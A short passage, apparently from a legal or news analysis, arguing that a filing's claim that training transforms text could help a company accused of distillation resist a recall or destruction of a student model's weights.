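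The filing also creates a practical problem for anyone seeking a recall, because a company accused of distillation could quote it in an American court. If training transforms text so thoroughly that the resulting model owes nothing to the text's authors, it is harder to argue that a student model's weights are the product of its teacher's answers and should be destroyed with them.
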